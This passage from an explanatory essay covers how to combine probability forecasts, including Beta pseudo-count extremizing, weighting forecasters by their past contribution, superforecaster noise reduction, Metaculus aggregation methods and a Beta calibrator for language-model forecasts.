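The number m comes from the survey statistics formula for effective votes, with shared knowledge in place of correlation. If ten forecasters each know a tenth of what matters and their average is 60%, the group forecast should be 61% when any two share 90% of their knowledge, 69% when they share half, and 86% when they share a fifth. The researchers also proved that, unless everyone knows the same things, moving this kind of average away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm.

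In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use pseudo-counts to show why it is usually right to push the average forecast away from the base rate, and when to pull it closer instead. Suppose two experts are forecasting whether a borrower will default. Both start from Beta(1,1), and each sees the records of two similar loans. An expert who sees two defaults moves to Beta(3,1) and forecasts a 75% chance of default.

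If both experts say 75% and saw different loans, four out of four borrowers defaulted. The right forecast is the mean of Beta(5,1), which is 83%. The average of 75% is too low because both experts' forecasts include the same two pseudo-counts, and the average gives that starting point too much weight. With k experts who each see n separate cases, the correct forecast lies further from the base rate than the average does by a factor of

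k(α + β + n)/(α + β + kn).

This factor is 4/3 for the two experts. With any number of experts, it is at most 1 + (α + β)/n, so the correction is small when each expert has seen a lot of evidence.

Now suppose that the experts had one of their two loans in common. Together they have seen only three loans, so the correct forecast moves less.

| Forecasts of the two experts | Average | Correct if they saw four different loans | Correct if one loan was the same |
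|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom right cell, the correct forecast is closer to 50% than the average is. The expert who says 75% saw two defaults, so the shared loan defaulted. The other expert's 50% then means that that expert's other loan was repaid. Two defaults in three loans give Beta(3,2), with a mean of 60%. The average counts the shared default twice. Lichtendahl and colleagues call moving the average toward 50% *anti-extremizing*, and find that it is appropriate more often when experts share more of their information.

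They also argue that an organiser should push forecasts away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 30% is strong evidence of rain. Suppose that two forecasters start from Beta(1,9), each see ten different relevant days, five of them wet, and say 30%. The correct combined forecast is 11/30, or 37%. The Beta curve with α = β = 5 turns 30% into 10%, which is the base rate, so it discards everything the forecasters learned. An organiser who fits α and β separately can avoid the largest errors, but neither the Beta curve nor the usual log-odds method includes the base rate explicitly.

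This matters for real tournaments because most of the events being forecast do not happen. When Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues worded all the Good Judgment questions so that yes meant a change from the status quo, they estimated that only about a fifth resolved yes.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a method with an explicit base rate on a million American mortgages from 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 73,000 used-car purchases, of which 12.3% were bad buys. The method combined the forecasts of three statistical and machine-learning models more accurately than existing methods did. Models trained on the same records share much of their information, so one would expect the standard practice of pushing the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 to do worst here.

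### Weighting forecasters by their past

A chair with a record of scores can also weight the forecasters. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen base each forecaster's weight on a comparison of the crowd's score with and without that forecaster. Weights based only on each forecaster's own average score ignore whether that forecaster adds anything to the others.

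Here is a small example with two past questions:

| | Question 1 (did not happen) | Question 2 (happened) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60% | 90% | 0.185 |
| Emil | 60% | 90% | 0.185 |
| Fay | 20% | 30% | 0.265 |
| Average of all three | 47% | 70% | 0.154 |

Fay has the worst score but contributes the most to the group. Without her, the group's score would worsen from 0.154 to 0.185. Without Dora it would worsen only to 0.160, because Emil always gives the same forecasts as she does. Fay's contribution is therefore 0.031, compared with 0.006 for each of the others.

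This kind of measure discounts duplicates, which no measure of individual accuracy can do. But it is a rule of thumb and doesn't necessarily give the best weights. Weights proportional to these contributions would give Fay 72% of the total, and the group would score 0.19 on the same two questions, worse than with equal weights. With so few questions, the contributions are also largely luck. Budescu and Chen's gains came from judges with much longer records.

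At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named its top 2% of forecasters *superforecasters* and invited them to work together in teams the next year. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams and 0.19 for untrained people working alone.

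This is good evidence that skill persists from one year to the next. If the top 2% had just been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average. The evidence doesn't show how much of their advantage was skill, because they also gained stronger teammates and a title to live up to. Some decline toward the average is inevitable, as with the students selected by face-recognition tests.

### Less noise, mostly

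To find what the better forecasters did differently, the same study separates three sources of error. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to overrate or underrate the chance of change. *Information* is how closely a forecaster's reading of the evidence follows what decides the event. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

Noise can make an informed forecaster less accurate than one who knows nothing. In the coin game, a forecaster who sees the first toss has an average Brier score of 0.125. Suppose another forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and mistakes them for the two tosses that count. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, and is wrong a quarter of the time, for an average score of 0.25. Someone who saw nothing and always said 25% would score 0.19.

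The researchers fitted a model with the three components to the tournament data and calculated how much each component contributed to each improvement. The last three columns give the reduction as a percentage of the weaker group's expected Brier score.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
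| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 9.9% | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.1% | 8.0% | 23.4% |

Noise reduction was the largest component every time. The most striking case is the hour-long training, which taught people to avoid biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. It hardly changed their bias but made their forecasts less noisy. The split among components depends on the model, which assumes normal distributions and forecasters unaware of their own noise. The model also explains only part of the superforecasters' lead over untrained individuals. It accounts for a 46.5% reduction in scores, while the actual scores differ by more than half.

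If noise is independent from person to person, averaging many forecasts removes most of it. The average of a large crowd would then already have much of the advantage that a superforecaster has over another individual. This may explain why picking the best forecasters has worked less well on Metaculus.

The forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, ranked the platform's users by their results before each question opened. It then compared the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 with everyone else and with the whole crowd on 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, using the same recency-weighted median for every group. The top-ranked groups did much better than equally small groups picked at random, which again suggests that skill persists. But they never clearly beat the whole crowd. The best five did worse than all the remaining forecasters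 combined, and the best thirty beat the remainder only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing even the lowest-ranked users made the crowd's forecasts slightly worse.

Two features of the test put the small groups at a disadvantage. People rarely update their forecasts, so the median of ten forecasters can become outdated, while the median of 200 keeps receiving new forecasts. New users also started with a slightly negative reputation score, so removing the lowest-ranked users may have removed mostly newcomers. The Metaculus Prediction did best overall. It weighted everyone by past performance and moved the combined probability away from 50%, without excluding anyone.

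### What the platforms do

Metaculus has nevertheless retired that method. Its help page lists the weighted Metaculus Prediction as deprecated since November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and doesn't use track records. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes it as a time-weighted aggregation of all individual forecasts. For a platform with hundreds of forecasters on a question, a gain of 0.001 is a weak reason to maintain a complicated model that users can't easily check.

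Track records still matter on the leaderboards, where short ones create the same problem as the newcomer with three out of three. Metaculus pads any record shorter than 40 questions with imaginary questions that score zero, so someone who averages 20 points on ten questions ranks as if the average were 5. The imaginary questions resemble pseudo-counts, except that none remain once someone has answered 40 real ones.

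In prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. No formula sets each trader's weight. Traders who stake more money move the price further, so the weights depend on wealth and confidence as well as skill.

Metaculus leaves forecasting bots out of its aggregate forecasts by default, though users can choose to include them. That default has become harder to defend on accuracy alone. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench, an independent comparison of human and AI forecasters, but had fallen to 22nd a year later, in October 2025. On Metaculus, bots had come close to the accuracy of the Community Prediction but remained behind professional forecasters. However, many bots run on the same few language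 models, so an unweighted median that included them could count one model's mistake many times.

### A Beta distribution for a language model's forecast

Language models that state probabilities tend to be overconfident, so their forecasts need the reverse of extremizing. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. A large language model first states a probability. The calibrator, a separate small language model with about a billion parameters, reads the question and that probability and produces a Beta distribution for the chance of the event. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures how uncertain that forecast is.

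The calibrator can't learn the variance from outcomes alone. If the chance of an event follows Beta(α, β), the event happens with probability α/(α + β), so a single outcome is equally probable under Beta(3,2) and Beta(30,20). The researchers therefore trained the calibrator on both the outcome of each question and the spread of human forecasts on it. They used a mixture of five Beta distributions rather than one, because opinion on a question can split into camps.

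The researchers collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and used another 1,917 to choose its settings. The test set contained 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoff of every language model in the study.

The table compares the calibrator with *isotonic regression*, a standard method that fits one rising step-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes. All figures are Brier scores.

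| Language model | Stated forecast | Isotonic regression | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Most of the improvement comes from recalibration of any kind, and the simple curve achieves at least four-fifths of it for every model. The calibrator adds a small further gain because it also reads the question, which lets it reorder the forecasts. A single rising curve never changes their order, so it can't help a model that rates the wrong events as more likely. With the calibrator, Claude Sonnet 4's chance of giving a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose from 72.3% to 74.2%.

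The human forecasts scored far better, at 0.061. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the human figure averages forecasts or prices over a period ending at the question's close, when much of the news was already out. The language models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones forecast better.

A harder test used 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which had supplied no training data. Isotonic regression slightly worsened the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score, from 0.238 to 0.244, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. The calibrator also improved the smaller Qwen model's score, from 0.258 to 0.235. These improvements are modest, given that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

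The variance of the calibrator's Beta distribution was also useful, since forecasts with a larger variance tended to have larger errors. The models' own statements of confidence were a poor guide to error. It is less clear what the variance measures. For Metaculus questions, the calibrator learned from disagreement between forecasters. Polymarket publishes only a price, so the researchers used the price's movement over time instead. A price can swing widely because of important news, even if the traders agree with one another at every moment.
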